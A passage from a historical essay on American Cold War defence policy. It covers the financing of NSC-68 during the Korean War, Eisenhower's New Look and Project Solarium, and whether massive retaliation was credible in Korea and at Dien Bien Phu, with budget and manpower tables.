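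The North Korean invasion supported only part of NSC-68's argument. *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* (*Air & Space Forces Magazine*, 2004) goes further, saying in its introduction to an extract from the report that the invasion vindicated Nitze. The invasion showed that a Communist government would use its army to take territory, and Truman's officials readily treated it as evidence of Soviet intentions. But Nitze's committee had worried most about Western Europe and a surprise atomic attack, and the invasion was weak evidence about either. The war did show, as the committee had argued, that the United States lacked forces for a local conflict. Truman committed American troops in Korea and had little left for a second crisis elsewhere.

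The first costed version, NSC-68/1, reached the council on 21 September. It put the programmes at $35.3 billion for fiscal year 1951, rising to $63.4 billion by 1953. On 30 September, nearly six months after receiving the report, Truman approved its conclusions as policy for the next four or five years, a decision recorded in NSC-68/2. He postponed any decision on the costs.

In late November China sent a large army against the American and other United Nations forces in Korea and drove them back. Truman asked Congress for another $16.8 billion for the Defense Department. The Joint Chiefs and George Marshall, who had replaced Johnson as Secretary of Defense, moved the target date for the planned forces from 1954 to June 1952. NSC-68/3, the revised version of 8 December, estimated that foreign aid, civil defence, stockpiles of raw materials, information programmes and internal security would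 together cost about $11 billion in fiscal year 1951 and nearly $13 billion the following year, which was close to Truman's old ceiling for the armed forces alone. It left the line for the armed forces blank, with a note that the Defense Department would supply the figures.

Truman approved the programmes on 14 December, as NSC-68/4, with that line still unfilled. He told Acheson and Marshall to look for ways to expand and accelerate them, and two days later he declared a national emergency. He eventually endorsed a defence budget of $48.2 billion for fiscal year 1951, more than three and a half times his original ceiling.

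### How the country paid, 1950 to 1953

Keyserling gave the council his own forecast on 8 December 1950. He expected military and related spending to reach an annual rate of about $70 billion in the first half of 1952, roughly a quarter of national output. He thought the country could manage this because the planned force of 3.2 million people would take about 4.5 percent of the labour force, compared with more than 17 percent at the peak of the Second World War.

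He expected it to cause some hardship. Factories would have to make at least 60 percent fewer cars and other consumer goods containing metal, and builders a third fewer houses. Total consumption in 1952 would be within 10 percent of the 1950 level, though the goods would suit buyers less well. The government would need wage and price controls and would have to allocate basic materials. Even with the tax increases then before Congress, he expected a deficit of more than $30 billion a year by early 1952. He placed the programme about halfway between business as usual and a really large national effort.

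The federal government's historical budget tables show what happened, in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Defence spending | Federal receipts | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 13.7 | 39.4 | −3.1 |
| 1951 | 23.6 | 51.6 | +6.1 |
| 1952 | 46.1 | 66.2 | −1.5 |
| 1953 | 52.8 | 69.6 | −6.5 |

Defence spending in 1951 was about half of the $48.2 billion budget because Congress authorizes weapons orders well before the Treasury pays for them. Defence spending nearly quadrupled in three years, and taxes covered almost all of it. Congress raised income and corporate taxes in 1950 and 1951 and added a special tax on excess profits. The combined deficit from 1951 to 1953 was about $2 billion, on $122 billion of defence spending. Spending on everything else fell from about $29 billion to $23 billion, partly because the Marshall Plan was ending and fewer Second World War veterans were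 drawing benefits.

Nitze remembered this differently in 1993, when he said that Truman's administration had relied heavily on deficit spending, which he had opposed and blamed for the persistent inflation that followed. The budget tables show he was wrong about the deficits, and the price record gives little support to his explanation of the inflation. Consumer prices rose about 8 percent in 1951, about 2 percent in 1952 and less than 1 percent in 1953. Much of the increase came in the first months of the Korean War, when families and businesses bought goods early because they expected shortages. Truman's officials froze most prices and wages in January 1951, using powers Congress had granted the previous September.

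Consumers also did better than Keyserling had expected. Adjusted for inflation, consumer spending was about 10 percent higher in 1953 than in 1950, while the population grew by about 5 percent. Some industries suffered. Car production fell from about 6.7 million in 1950 to 4.3 million in 1952, partly because of a steel strike, then recovered to more than 6 million in 1953. National output grew by about 18 percent over the three years, and defence took more than half of the increase.

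Nitze and Keyserling were therefore right that the economy could pay for a military budget three or four times as large without lowering the general standard of living. They were also right that this would take higher taxes and controls, though the committee's talk of siphoning off growth made that easy to overlook. But the evidence covers only three years, and the economy began them with idle workers and factories. By 1953 fewer than 3 percent of the labour force were unemployed, so the next increase in defence spending would have been harder to finance in the same way.

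Congress also probably would not have voted for the money and taxes in peacetime. The committee had insisted that free countries must disprove the claim that they mobilise only in war. Yet Truman received the report in April 1950 and had neither approved it nor asked Congress for the money when war broke out in June. Most of the money came after American troops were fighting. The economy had room for American means to grow in these years, but winning political support for that growth took the help of a war that nobody on the committee had planned on.

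### The critics

Kennan and Charles Bohlen, the State Department's other leading specialist on the Soviet Union, attacked the first premise, complaining that the draft exaggerated the Soviet ambition to expand. Bohlen thought that Soviet leaders cared most about keeping power at home, next about controlling their satellites, and only after that about spreading communism. Nitze changed the wording to bring it closer to this ranking but never satisfied the two men.

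The change did not affect the argument. The final text puts power at home first, as Bohlen wanted, but adds that Soviet leaders cannot secure it without expanding. Bohlen's ranking implied that they would give up any foreign gain that endangered their rule, so a modest risk of war might stop them. The committee thought they could not stop expanding for long and that only superior strength would hold them back. In 1993 Nitze still maintained that the conflict had an "absolute ideological quality" that ruled out compromise, though he admitted that others disagreed. The events of 1950 could not settle the dispute, since a cautious government and a patient but ambitious one might behave alike for years.

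William Schaub, an official in the Bureau of the Budget, made a different complaint in May 1950, that the committee had divided the world too neatly between freedom and slavery. Some governments on the American side did not give their people much freedom, and many people in poor countries did not see their choice in those terms. He also thought the committee had seriously underrated economic and social change as a force in the conflict. The committee did write that Asian governments needed better administration and more effective institutions, and it recommended some increase in economic aid. But the later versions show that Schaub had reason to worry. By December, as the arms programme took up more resources, officials had cut economic aid outside the NATO countries to what they considered the minimum, and planned to send perhaps three-quarters of their military assistance as American-made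 weapons.

The estimates of Soviet strength were another weakness. A third of the 175 Soviet divisions were at full strength, another third were at half strength, and the rest were skeleton units waiting for recruits. Their combined manpower equalled fewer than 90 full divisions, about half the official total. Even so, the Soviet army was far larger than anything the Western allies could put in the field, and the Soviet government could have filled the skeleton divisions in a mobilisation. A smaller Soviet army weakened the case for urgency, but it also made the committee's remedy more practical, because Western Europe would have needed fewer troops to defend itself.

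By the committee's own percentages, the Soviet Union was spending about $9 billion a year on defence and the United States about $16 billion. The committee explained that a dollar bought considerably more in the Soviet Union, mainly because soldiers and civilians there lived so poorly, and that the Soviet Union used nearly twice as much steel as the United States for military purposes. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the claim of a growing Soviet lead relied heavily on estimates of what Soviet money could buy.

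Gaddis and Nitze argued in *International Security* in 1980 about whether the report had widened American interests. Gaddis thought it had, because the committee derived those interests from the Soviet threat, so they grew whenever the threat did. Nitze denied it, and in his 1993 lecture he still described the report as a reaffirmation of NSC 20/4, the policy paper that Kennan had guided in 1948, with a much greater effort and more emphasis on military strength.

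The text supports Nitze about the objectives. The committee repeated those of NSC 20/4 word for word, and its conclusions blamed the unfavourable trend on inadequate programmes rather than on any mistake in the country's aims. But it changed the standard for deciding how much strength was enough. Existing commitments were not the only measure, it wrote, and military strength "more properly should be related to the world situation". A government can count its treaties and decide not to sign more, but an adversary can make the world situation more dangerous at any time. I think Gaddis was right about the effect, though Nitze could fairly say he had added no new objective.

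In one respect the committee asked for less than its critics sometimes suggest. It wrote that it was "not essential to match item for item with the Soviet Union", so the United States did not need as many tanks or divisions as its adversary, and the government could choose its weapons. But the committee gave the government very little choice about where to use them. It called for an adequate defence of North America, Britain, Western Europe, Alaska, the western Pacific, Africa and the Middle East, and of the sea and air routes to all of them.

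The Pentagon could not provide even that. Its planners warned in NSC-68/1 that their programme would not be enough if the report meant defeating Soviet-backed attacks in any theatre the Soviet Union chose, without attacking the Soviet Union itself. They added that trying to do so on the Soviet periphery might "seriously dissipate our strength" without involving the Soviet Union directly. In NSC-68/4, Truman accepted a similar warning that the planned forces would help to deter such attacks but would not be adequate to defeat them. The programme was priced at up to $63.4 billion a year, almost five times the old ceiling, and still left part of the gap open.

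## Means that are limited: Eisenhower's New Look

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, with American troops still fighting in Korea and defence spending almost four times as high as when the war began. The day before his inauguration, Truman's officials had finished NSC 141, a paper that by Eisenhower's account called for another $20 billion or so. Eisenhower wanted containment, but also lower taxes and a balanced budget. According to an *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States, the State Department's published record, the National Security Council spent February and early March reviewing its security policies together with their costs. The defence policy Eisenhower approved that October became known as the New Look.

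### Why overspending counted as a defeat

Nitze's committee had argued that a growing economy could supply what the Soviet danger required. Eisenhower agreed that it could for a while, but the danger had no foreseeable end. In the National Security Council (1953) record of a meeting on 7 October, he argued that Americans would willingly make large sacrifices for one, two or three years, but that no eloquence would persuade them to do so indefinitely. To keep raising the money after that, the government would have to impose tight controls on the economy.

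Eisenhower warned in July that the more a government used controls to get what people did not want to give, the more it lost the liberty it was trying to save, until the country became a "garrison state", according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1953). He regarded that as a kind of defeat. In October he reminded the council that the country was defending a way of life as well as a territory and a population, and said that it could beat the whole world if it adopted Hitler's system.

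Overspending could also weaken the country militarily. Eisenhower's advisers thought persistent deficits would cause inflation and heavy taxes would discourage work and investment. Either would slow the economic growth that American strength depended on in a long contest and that the country would have to draw on in a war.

The council admitted in the policy it eventually adopted that there was "no precise level or duration" of spending at which an economy would suffer serious harm. It said only that the dangers grew as spending rose. Eisenhower was judging how long voters would put up with high taxes, and several of his advisers thought he was too pessimistic.

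### Project Solarium

Before choosing a policy, Eisenhower wanted to hear the alternatives from people who would argue for them well. Project Solarium, named after the White House sunroom where the idea arose, gave three teams of seven officers and officials about six weeks to develop a policy each. They presented these to the National Security Council on 16 July 1953. The council's executive secretary circulated summaries of all three in *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary* (Lay, 1953).

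George Kennan, whom Dulles had eased out of the State Department a few months earlier, led Task Force A. His team argued that time favoured the United States as long as it kept its forces and alliances strong, because Soviet power would eventually decline until it no longer threatened anyone. The team would resist Soviet expansion with force where necessary, but would try to keep any fighting local. In keeping with Kennan's views, it wanted to concentrate aid in Asia and the Middle East on the few countries that had the potential to become strong. The programme would cost about $40 billion a year in the long run, and the team thought the economy could sustain that for ten years or more. It saw the tax problem as mainly political and psychological, and wanted taxes kept at about the 1953 level.

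Task Force B, under Major General James McCormack, proposed drawing a line around the whole Soviet bloc and announcing that the United States would treat any military advance across it as the start of a general war. The team looked for a shorter line that would leave out less important areas but could not find one. Each version either gave up overseas bases and industrial resources or ignored promises the United States had already made. If local Communists took power outside the bloc without an invasion, the United States would decide for itself what to do. The team did not claim that its plan would cut defence costs, but thought that costs would stabilise and that the country would save the cost of small wars like the one in Korea.

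Admiral Richard Conolly's Task Force C thought time was working against the United States. It wanted to break up the Soviet bloc through propaganda, covert operations, economic pressure and some military action. If fighting continued in Korea, it wanted the United States to use atomic weapons there and extend the air and sea war to China, and it wanted the Chinese Nationalists to capture the island of Hainan. It expected American allies to object and proposed revealing the full plan to them only gradually. It estimated the cost at about $60 billion a year in fiscal 1954 and 1955, falling below $45 billion by 1958.

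All three teams denied that the risk of national bankruptcy set the limit on defence spending. In Task Force B's summary, the limit was what the country could produce, and inflation did not belong "in the same scales" as national survival. The pressure for economy in the New Look therefore came from elsewhere in the government. Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's special assistant for national security, reported that the president thought the similarities between the presentations mattered more than the differences and asked the teams to combine their best features. They refused because Task Forces A and C disagreed about what Soviet leaders wanted and thought a combined policy would be a watered-down compromise that neither really accepted. Eisenhower "seemed very put out" when Cutler told him.

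The council's staff partly combined the three proposals anyway. The resulting policy, NSC 162/2, kept Task Force A's patience and emphasis on allies, part of Task Force B's threat to retaliate against the Soviet Union itself, and a weaker version of Task Force C's covert pressure.

In the 16 July discussion, someone also raised the possibility of concentrating on the West and letting the Middle and Far East go. The summary records the objection that the allies could not manage without the resources and dollar earnings of those regions. If Japan's industry joined the Soviet side, the United States would have to spend much more on defence. Nitze's committee had made the same case against isolation in 1950, and Eisenhower repeated it in October about Western Europe. He wanted a much cheaper policy than Nitze did, but both men thought giving up an industrial region would cost more than defending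 it.

### The argument in the council

On 7 October the council met to settle the disagreements in the first draft. Treasury Secretary George Humphrey and Budget Director Joseph Dodge wanted the draft to describe the weakening of the economy as a threat in its own right, alongside Soviet power, and to commit the government to substantially balancing the budget by cutting spending. Humphrey said that if the country was going to face the Soviet threat over a long time, it "must spend less" and "do less" than it was doing.

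John Foster Dulles strongly opposed giving the budget priority over everything else. Nobody had yet told the council what the defence of the allies would cost, he said, so a decision to balance the budget would be "reached in the dark". He asked why the government proposed drastic cuts only in defence when it was spending $2 billion a year on agricultural price supports. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson said it would be a terrible day if they ever told the American people that a balanced budget came before national defence. Arthur Flemming, who ran the mobilisation office, preferred higher taxes and more controls if the Soviet threat required them. C. D. Jackson, a presidential adviser, wanted the council to say plainly that defence mattered much more than balancing budgets or lowering taxes.

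In written comments, the Joint Chiefs had argued that the country must defeat the Soviet threat even if doing so changed the American way of life. Eisenhower disagreed, but he preferred their comments to the draft because he too doubted that the country could keep up such a defence without drastic change. He sided with Humphrey on the long run and with Dulles and Wilson on the immediate future. He said that he had never promised to balance the budget in any particular year, and that much of the foreign aid money had been well spent.

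The council compromised between the two sides. The government would "meet the necessary costs" of essential policies while keeping those costs to a minimum, and would make "a determined effort" to balance the budget unless the world situation changed. The text supported both positions, so a department could use it to defend a programme or to attack it.

At the meeting of 29 October, Admiral Robert Carney, the chief of naval operations, objected on behalf of the Joint Chiefs to giving nuclear striking power priority over other forces. According to the National Security Council (1953) account, he said that the armed forces could not change their composition as long as their military commitments stayed the same. When Humphrey asked heatedly when the change would come, Carney replied, "when you change our commitments".

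Dulles thought Carney had misunderstood what a commitment was. He said the United States had promised to go to war if anyone attacked a NATO country, but had never promised to keep a particular number of soldiers in Europe or to fight in the place attacked. If the Soviet Union invaded Norway, the United States would probably retaliate somewhere else, where it had a clear military advantage. If the forces in Europe were part of the promise, as Carney thought, the government could not shrink them without breaking it. On Dulles's reading, the army Truman had sent to Europe was only one way to keep the promise, and the government could use bombers instead.

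Eisenhower sided with Dulles. He said that deterring a war was even more important than winning one, and that no deterrent compared with retaliatory power. He refused to let the record mention the Joint Chiefs' dissent, and pointed out somewhat heatedly that their role was only to advise him. But he also told Humphrey that the armed forces were too large and complicated to change quickly, and that an abrupt withdrawal would damage allied morale.

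### What the council adopted

Eisenhower approved NSC 162/2 the next day. In paragraph 1, the National Security Council (1953) stated the problem as he had suggested on 7 October, that the country had to meet the Soviet threat without seriously harming its economy, values and institutions. Humphrey and Dodge had got the economic danger acknowledged on the first page, though the council did not call it equal to the Soviet threat.

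The council set out its economic reasoning in paragraphs 19 to 28. Tax rates were already close to their Second World War peak, yet the government had run a deficit of $9.4 billion in fiscal year 1953 and expected one of $3.8 billion the next year. (Modern budget tables, which include Social Security and other trust funds, put the 1953 deficit at $6.5 billion.) Laws in force would soon reduce revenue by $8 billion a year, although Eisenhower had asked Congress to cancel $3 billion of that reduction. The council did not want to borrow much more because it thought that would be inflationary. But it did not regard American means as fixed, and in paragraph 28 it allowed temporary departures from these rules to deal with a recession or to achieve "overriding national objectives".

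In paragraph 9 the council asked for strong armed forces, with the emphasis on the ability to inflict "massive retaliatory damage" on an attacker. Carney had opposed this emphasis. The paragraph also asked for American and allied forces that could move quickly to resist an attack and hold vital areas, and for enough industrial capacity to win a general war. The council wanted all this "at the lowest feasible cost" (paragraph 34). Truman's planners had worked toward a date by which the country must be ready for war, but the council dropped that idea. Humphrey thought such dates led to a desperate rush.

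Under paragraph 35, allies would have to supply most of the ground troops needed to resist local attacks. The draft had included a statement that the United States could not supply them itself, but the council removed those words on 29 October, which left Eisenhower free to send American soldiers. Humphrey worried that European governments such as France's were already going broke and that the United States would eventually have to pay for any overspending by its allies.

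In paragraph 39 the council wrote that in the event of hostilities it would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". It asked for advance consent from allies whose territory the bombers would use, and ordered that the policy stay secret for the time being. Eisenhower had been more cautious on 7 October, when he told the Joint Chiefs to count on nuclear weapons in a general war but not to plan on using them in "minor affairs". He also warned that announcing a decision to use them would upset the whole world. The written policy did not distinguish between general war and minor affairs. The threat had to deter local attacks as well as a general war, and the council had written in paragraph 6 that it might deter local attacks less well as the Soviet Union acquired more nuclear weapons.

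### The commitments stayed

In paragraph 13 the council listed about forty countries whose invasion would, under existing treaties or policies, involve the United States in war with the Soviet Union, or at least with China. They were the members of NATO, West Germany, Berlin, Japan, the Philippines, Australia, New Zealand, the American republics and South Korea. An attack on Indochina or on Formosa (Taiwan), where the Chinese Nationalists had retreated in 1949, would "probably" compel a military response as well. The council kept all the commitments Truman had left and added that the United States should uphold collective security through the United Nations "even in areas not of vital strategic importance".

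The council came closest to trimming commitments in paragraph 38, where it admitted that American forces abroad were "over-extended" and had therefore lost mobility and initiative. Humphrey and the Joint Chiefs wanted to bring many of them home eventually. But the council warned that any major withdrawal from Europe or the Far East would look like a loss of interest in defending those regions and would seriously weaken the alliance. It told American diplomats to persuade the allies that a more mobile force, and a promise to "strike back hard" at any aggressor, would protect them better than troops on the spot.

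Persuading them took longer than Eisenhower had hoped. He considered the American divisions in Europe an emergency measure, but thought they had greatly raised European morale and that removing them abruptly would destroy it. The council agreed in principle to bring troops home over several years, but left the paragraph saying so out of the policy in case it leaked. At the end of the decade, five American divisions were still in West Germany.

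Eisenhower withdrew most of the divisions that had fought in Korea, but two American divisions remained. In a later discussion recorded in Foreign Relations of the United States, Dulles reported that his officials in the field unanimously opposed further reductions because they thought people would see another withdrawal as more evidence that Western countries meant to cut their commitments in Asia.

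The government then promised to help more countries. In September 1954 the United States signed the treaty that created the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, which extended its promises to Thailand and Pakistan. A protocol extended the treaty's protection to Cambodia, Laos and southern Vietnam. In December the United States signed a defence treaty with the Nationalist government on Taiwan. West Germany joined NATO in May 1955, which formally guaranteed a country that the United States already intended to defend.

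These treaties were not all equally binding. In Southeast Asia each member promised only to act against an armed attack according to its own constitutional processes, and the council had already expected to fight for Indochina and Taiwan. But a treaty is much harder to drop than an expectation in a secret paper. When Chinese forces threatened Nationalist-held islands off the mainland in 1958, Dulles and Eisenhower (1958) publicly cited the treaty obligation to Taiwan in *The Communist Threat in the Taiwan Area*.

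According to *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Watson, 1998), the Joint Chiefs' official history of 1953 and 1954, Eisenhower decided on drastic military cutbacks in December 1954. His government signed the treaty with Taiwan the same month. The New Look mainly substituted nuclear weapons and allied troops for the forces Eisenhower cut, even as he added commitments. Watson describes much the same exchange as an effort to get the most firepower out of fewer men and units.

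The government narrowed some of its aims. Republicans had talked in the 1952 campaign of liberating Eastern Europe, but in paragraph 5 the council concluded that no major Soviet satellite could leave the bloc without Moscow's consent or a war. In paragraph 12 it expected to end most grants of economic aid to its main allies. Neither change released the United States from defending anyone, because it had never promised to free Eastern Europe by force and its allies kept their security guarantees after the grants ended.

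Eisenhower had as much to defend as Truman and somewhat fewer ways to defend it, so the New Look depended on whether Moscow and Beijing believed the nuclear threat. Describing it as trimming commitments because it held spending down is therefore misleading. That description implies that Eisenhower reduced what the United States might have to fight for, and that this made his lower budgets safe.

### What it saved

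The federal government's historical budget tables show how far spending fell. The figures are for fiscal years, and the first two columns are in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Defence spending | Surplus or deficit | Defence as share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 52.8 | −6.5 | 14% |
| 1954 | 49.3 | −1.2 | 13% |
| 1955 | 42.7 | −3.0 | 11% |
| 1956 | 42.5 | +3.9 | 10% |
| 1957 | 45.4 | +3.4 | 10% |
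| 1958 | 46.8 | −2.8 | 10% |
| 1959 | 49.0 | −12.8 | 10% |
| 1960 | 48.1 | +0.3 | 9% |

Spending fell by about $10 billion in three years, but the fighting in Korea ended in July 1953, and some of that drop would have happened under any president. The New Look saved a great deal compared with NSC 141, which would have pushed spending above $70 billion if Eisenhower's figure was right and the increase had come on top of the 1953 level. It saved little or nothing compared with Task Force A's programme. Kennan's team had estimated a long-run cost of about $40 billion a year, and Eisenhower never got below $42.5 billion. The two totals may not cover exactly the same items, but the country seems to have spent roughly what Kennan's team had estimated, and bought more nuclear weapons and fewer soldiers with it.

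Spending also rose again after 1956. Defence's share of output kept drifting down only because the economy grew faster than the defence budget, which is close to what Nitze and Keyserling had expected growth to do. Eisenhower thought growth depended on restraint, and the figures cannot show whether a larger military budget would have slowed it.

The economic record of the 1950s bears on Eisenhower's fear of a garrison state. Defence took about a tenth of output for the rest of the decade, a burden without precedent in peacetime. Eisenhower had ended Truman's wage and price controls within two months of taking office and did not need to bring them back. Consumer prices rose by about 1.5 percent a year between 1953 and 1960. The government ran a surplus in three of the seven years after 1953, and its one large deficit, in 1959, came mostly from a recession. Task Force A was right that the country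 could sustain this much for ten years, but the record does not show what would have happened at 15 or 20 percent, where Eisenhower's worry was more serious.

The cuts in manpower were much more uneven than the cuts in money. Defense Department figures give the number of people on active duty, in thousands, at the end of each June.

| | 1950 | 1953 | 1957 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 593 | 1,534 | 998 | 873 |
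| Navy | 382 | 794 | 677 | 618 |
| Marine Corps | 74 | 249 | 201 | 171 |
| Air Force | 411 | 978 | 920 | 815 |
| Total | 1,460 | 3,555 | 2,796 | 2,476 |

The Army lost 43 percent of its strength between 1953 and 1960, and the Air Force lost 17 percent. About three-fifths of the total reduction came from the Army, which would have had to fight another war like Korea. Still, the armed forces of 1960 were 70 percent larger than those of June 1950. Eisenhower's limits were far looser than Truman's had been before Korea, when the ceiling was $13 billion.

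### Costs outside the defence budget

The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, made the warheads, so their cost did not appear in the armed services' budgets, though the historical tables include it in total defence spending. The commission spent about $1.8 billion in 1953 and about $2.6 billion in 1960, and over those years the American stockpile grew from a little over 1,000 warheads to more than 18,000. The additional warheads were cheap partly because Truman had already approved the new plants that produced the uranium and plutonium. Eisenhower's budgets would have looked less economical if he had needed to start building those plants himself.

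Congress cut foreign aid, although paragraph 35's reliance on allied soldiers might have been expected to increase it. It appropriated about $6 billion for the main aid programme for fiscal year 1953 and usually around $3 billion a year from 1955 onwards. The saving depended on European governments paying more for their own defence, which their recovering economies made easier. Elsewhere the United States paid directly for the soldiers who replaced its own. In November 1954 it agreed to support South Korean armed forces of up to 720,000 people, several times the number of American troops who stayed there. This was good value because a South Korean soldier cost far less than an American one, but it was a continuing expense for a commitment that looks smaller if only American troops are counted.

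The cost of covert action is harder to establish because the Central Intelligence Agency's budget was secret. In paragraph 43 the council approved "all feasible diplomatic, political, economic and covert measures" to keep parties under Soviet control from gaining power in other countries. The agency had helped to overthrow Iran's government two months earlier, and did the same in Guatemala in June 1954. Declassified records put the initial budgets for the two operations at about $1 million and $3 million. Eisenhower could have paid for hundreds of such operations with what he saved between 1953 and 1956. The damage from the Iran coup was mostly political and came later. Many Iranians still resented the coup in 1979, when they overthrew the shah it had kept in power.

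## Threats in place of forces: was massive retaliation credible?

The National Security Council wanted its nuclear policy kept secret, but a threat cannot deter an adversary who does not know about it. On 12 January 1954 Dulles explained the policy to the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. In this speech, *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, Dulles (1954) said the government had decided to rely mainly on "a great capacity to retaliate, instantly, by means and at places of our choosing". People soon called this *massive retaliation*, the threat to answer even local aggression with large-scale nuclear attack.

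Dulles argued that if the United States always fought where and how the enemy chose, it would have to be ready for every kind of war in every climate. He compared his alternative to a town where people lock their doors but do not post an armed guard in every house, because burglars know that the police will probably catch and punish them. He called the result "a maximum deterrent at a bearable cost".

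Dulles had to qualify his massive retaliation speech almost at once. According to TIME's *STRATEGY*, he spent most of a week explaining it to reporters, Congress and the public, and insisted he had never said that the United States would always retaliate instantly. He said the important thing was the ability to do so. An adversary therefore had to guess how likely retaliation was.

### How a small chance of punishment can deter

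*Credibility* is the degree to which an adversary believes that a government will carry out a threat or promise. A simple calculation shows why Dulles could hope to manage with rather little of it. Suppose a challenger gains G if it seizes a place and goes unpunished, and loses C if it is punished. If it puts the chance of punishment at p, its expected result from attacking is (1 − p)G − pC. Staying at home gets it zero, so it is deterred when p is greater than G/(G + C), which is small when C is much larger than G.

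Suppose the challenger values the place at 10 and would lose 1,000 from nuclear retaliation. Then G/(G + C) is 10/1,010, or about 1 percent. A Soviet leader who thought there was a 2 percent chance of American retaliation would expect to lose about 10 by attacking, and would do better not to attack.

An army defending the place would impose a much smaller loss. If defeat on the ground meant a loss of 10 for the challenger, the chance of defeat would have to exceed 50 percent to deter an attack. The United States would need enough soldiers in each place the challenger might attack to make it expect to lose. One force of bombers, by contrast, could cover all of those places as long as the adversary saw a small chance that the United States would carry out its threat. The same arithmetic applies to any rare but heavy penalty, including one aimed at an AI developer.

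### When punishment also ruins the punisher

The calculation treats p as a fixed number, but p depends on what the defender would choose to do after an attack. Suppose the United States would lose 10 if the place fell. If it would lose only 5 by launching a nuclear strike, it would be better off striking, and the challenger should expect it to. If the challenger can strike back and inflict a loss of 1,000, the United States would be better off giving up the place. The challenger can work this out, so p falls towards zero. Dulles's comparison with the police fails here because a burglar cannot retaliate on that scale.

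The chance of retaliation does not have to fall to zero. A president might retaliate out of anger, or because he thought that backing down once would invite worse. A local fight might also grow into a nuclear war that neither government had chosen. When a 1 percent chance is enough to deter an adversary, these possibilities can be sufficient. But a government that relies on them relies partly on its adversary's fear of an accident or a mistake.

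The National Security Council had predicted most of this in paragraph 6 of NSC 162/2. It expected both countries to reach "atomic plenty", when each could badly damage the other but neither could prevent retaliation. It reasoned that the more damage each country would suffer in a general war, the less either could use the threat of one to stop a local attack. It also feared that a government might misjudge its opponent's reaction and turn a local conflict into a general war. It proposed telling the Soviet Union plainly which actions would almost certainly lead to war. Such warnings could reduce misunderstanding, but they could not make the United States more willing to suffer a nuclear attack for a distant country.

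A challenger can also take what it wants in small pieces. Suppose the whole place is worth 10 to the challenger, and nuclear punishment would mean a loss of 1,000. A 2 percent chance of punishment is then enough to deter it from seizing the whole place. If it takes only a tenth, worth 1, the chance of punishment might fall to 0.05 percent, because hardly anyone would start a nuclear war over so little. The challenger can expect to gain about 0.5 from that step, and roughly 5 from ten such steps if the chance does not rise along the way. A chance of about 0.1 percent would be enough to protect the smaller prize, but the defender's willingness to punish may fall faster than the value of the prize.

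### Korea, 1953

In the January speech, Dulles claimed that the threat had already worked once, in Korea. The fighting there had stopped, he said, because the enemy faced the possibility that it would soon spread beyond the limits the enemy had chosen.

Barnes, in *Ending the Korean War*, identifies three American warnings, all in May 1953. Dulles hinted to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that the United States would widen the war if the Communist side refused its terms. General Mark Clark, the United Nations commander, wrote to the Communist commanders that the talks had entered their last stage. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, stressed to the Soviet foreign minister how serious the final offer was. The armistice followed on 27 July.

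But the Communist side had begun to give way before any of these warnings. The only major issue left was whether prisoners would be sent home against their will. Stalin died on 5 March, and his successors wanted calmer relations with the West. On 31 March the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, accepted that after the fighting stopped, a neutral country could hold prisoners who did not want to go home. In May, under pressure from Britain and other allies, the United States dropped a tougher proposal and accepted terms close to an Indian plan that the United Nations had approved in December 1952. Its threat therefore came with a concession, and Barnes concludes that the threat at most hastened an agreement that was already coming.

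In History News Network's *Historian William I. Hitchcock schools policymakers*, Hitchcock doubts that there was any nuclear threat. He points out that Dulles did not mention nuclear weapons to Nehru and that Nehru did not pass the message to China. In his account, Dulles invented the story for *Life* magazine in 1956. The historian James Hershberg said in Deseret News' *Ike Planned to Hit Hard if China Broke Shaky Truce* (1994) that Soviet documents also pointed to Stalin's death as a possible cause of the armistice.

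Some historians still accept Dulles's version, and Chinese leaders knew without Nehru's help that the United States had atomic bombs. But they had also known this in 1950, and according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rethinking Nuclear Deterrence*, they thought an American nuclear attack was possible and entered the war anyway. Korea is therefore poor evidence for Dulles's claim, though his government treated it as proof.

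After the armistice, Eisenhower's advisers had to decide what to do if the fighting resumed. *Targeting China* (Jones, 2008) reports that Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed a massive atomic strike in December 1953 but admitted that the Chiefs had not yet chosen the targets. Eisenhower wanted to hit China hard, including Peking. Dulles, who would make his speech six weeks later, warned that an all-out war with China might bring in the Soviet Union and would isolate the United States from its allies. Nobody attacked, but we cannot tell how much of that was due to the threat and how much to three years of exhausting war.

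### Dien Bien Phu, 1954

In March 1954 the Viet Minh, the Communist-led movement fighting French rule in Vietnam, besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. The United States was paying for about three-quarters of the French war. Dulles had already warned that a Chinese invasion of Indochina would have "grave consequences which might not be confined to Indochina". On 29 March he called for "united action" by a group of countries. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Viet Minh Attack Dien Bien Phu* describes this call as a warning to both China and the Viet Minh.

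French and American officials in Saigon drew up a plan, Operation Vulture, for American bombers to attack the besiegers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Domino* reports that the French foreign minister said the United States had also raised the possibility of using nuclear weapons, and that American officials denied it. Several of Eisenhower's advisers favoured atomic bombs, but the National Park Service reports that he rejected them as too destructive. He did not order conventional bombing either. The garrison fell on 7 May, and in July an agreement at Geneva left the Viet Minh in control of northern Vietnam.

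Historians disagree about whether Eisenhower was bluffing, and he left little evidence either way. As Vietnam War Commemoration's *United States Debate over Intervention at Dien Bien Phu* explains, some think he and Dulles never meant to fight and talked about intervention to make China reduce its support for the Viet Minh. Others think he would have intervened if Congress had agreed.

Dulles's explicit threat concerned an invasion by the Chinese army, and China did not invade. It instead sent the Viet Minh guns and advisers, which were enough to defeat the French garrison. The threat may have helped keep the Chinese army out, but it could not save the garrison. Teaching American History's *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (1954), a critique written that March, had warned that the United States might have no answer at all in Indochina, and argued that bombing Moscow or Peking was no reply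 to a revolution.

### The Taiwan Strait, 1954 to 1958

China had no nuclear weapons in the 1950s, so attacking it would have been less dangerous for the United States than attacking the Soviet Union. That should have made the threat unusually believable. The dispute was over several small islands close to the Chinese coast that the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan still held. The most important were Jinmen and Mazu, then better known as Quemoy and Matsu.

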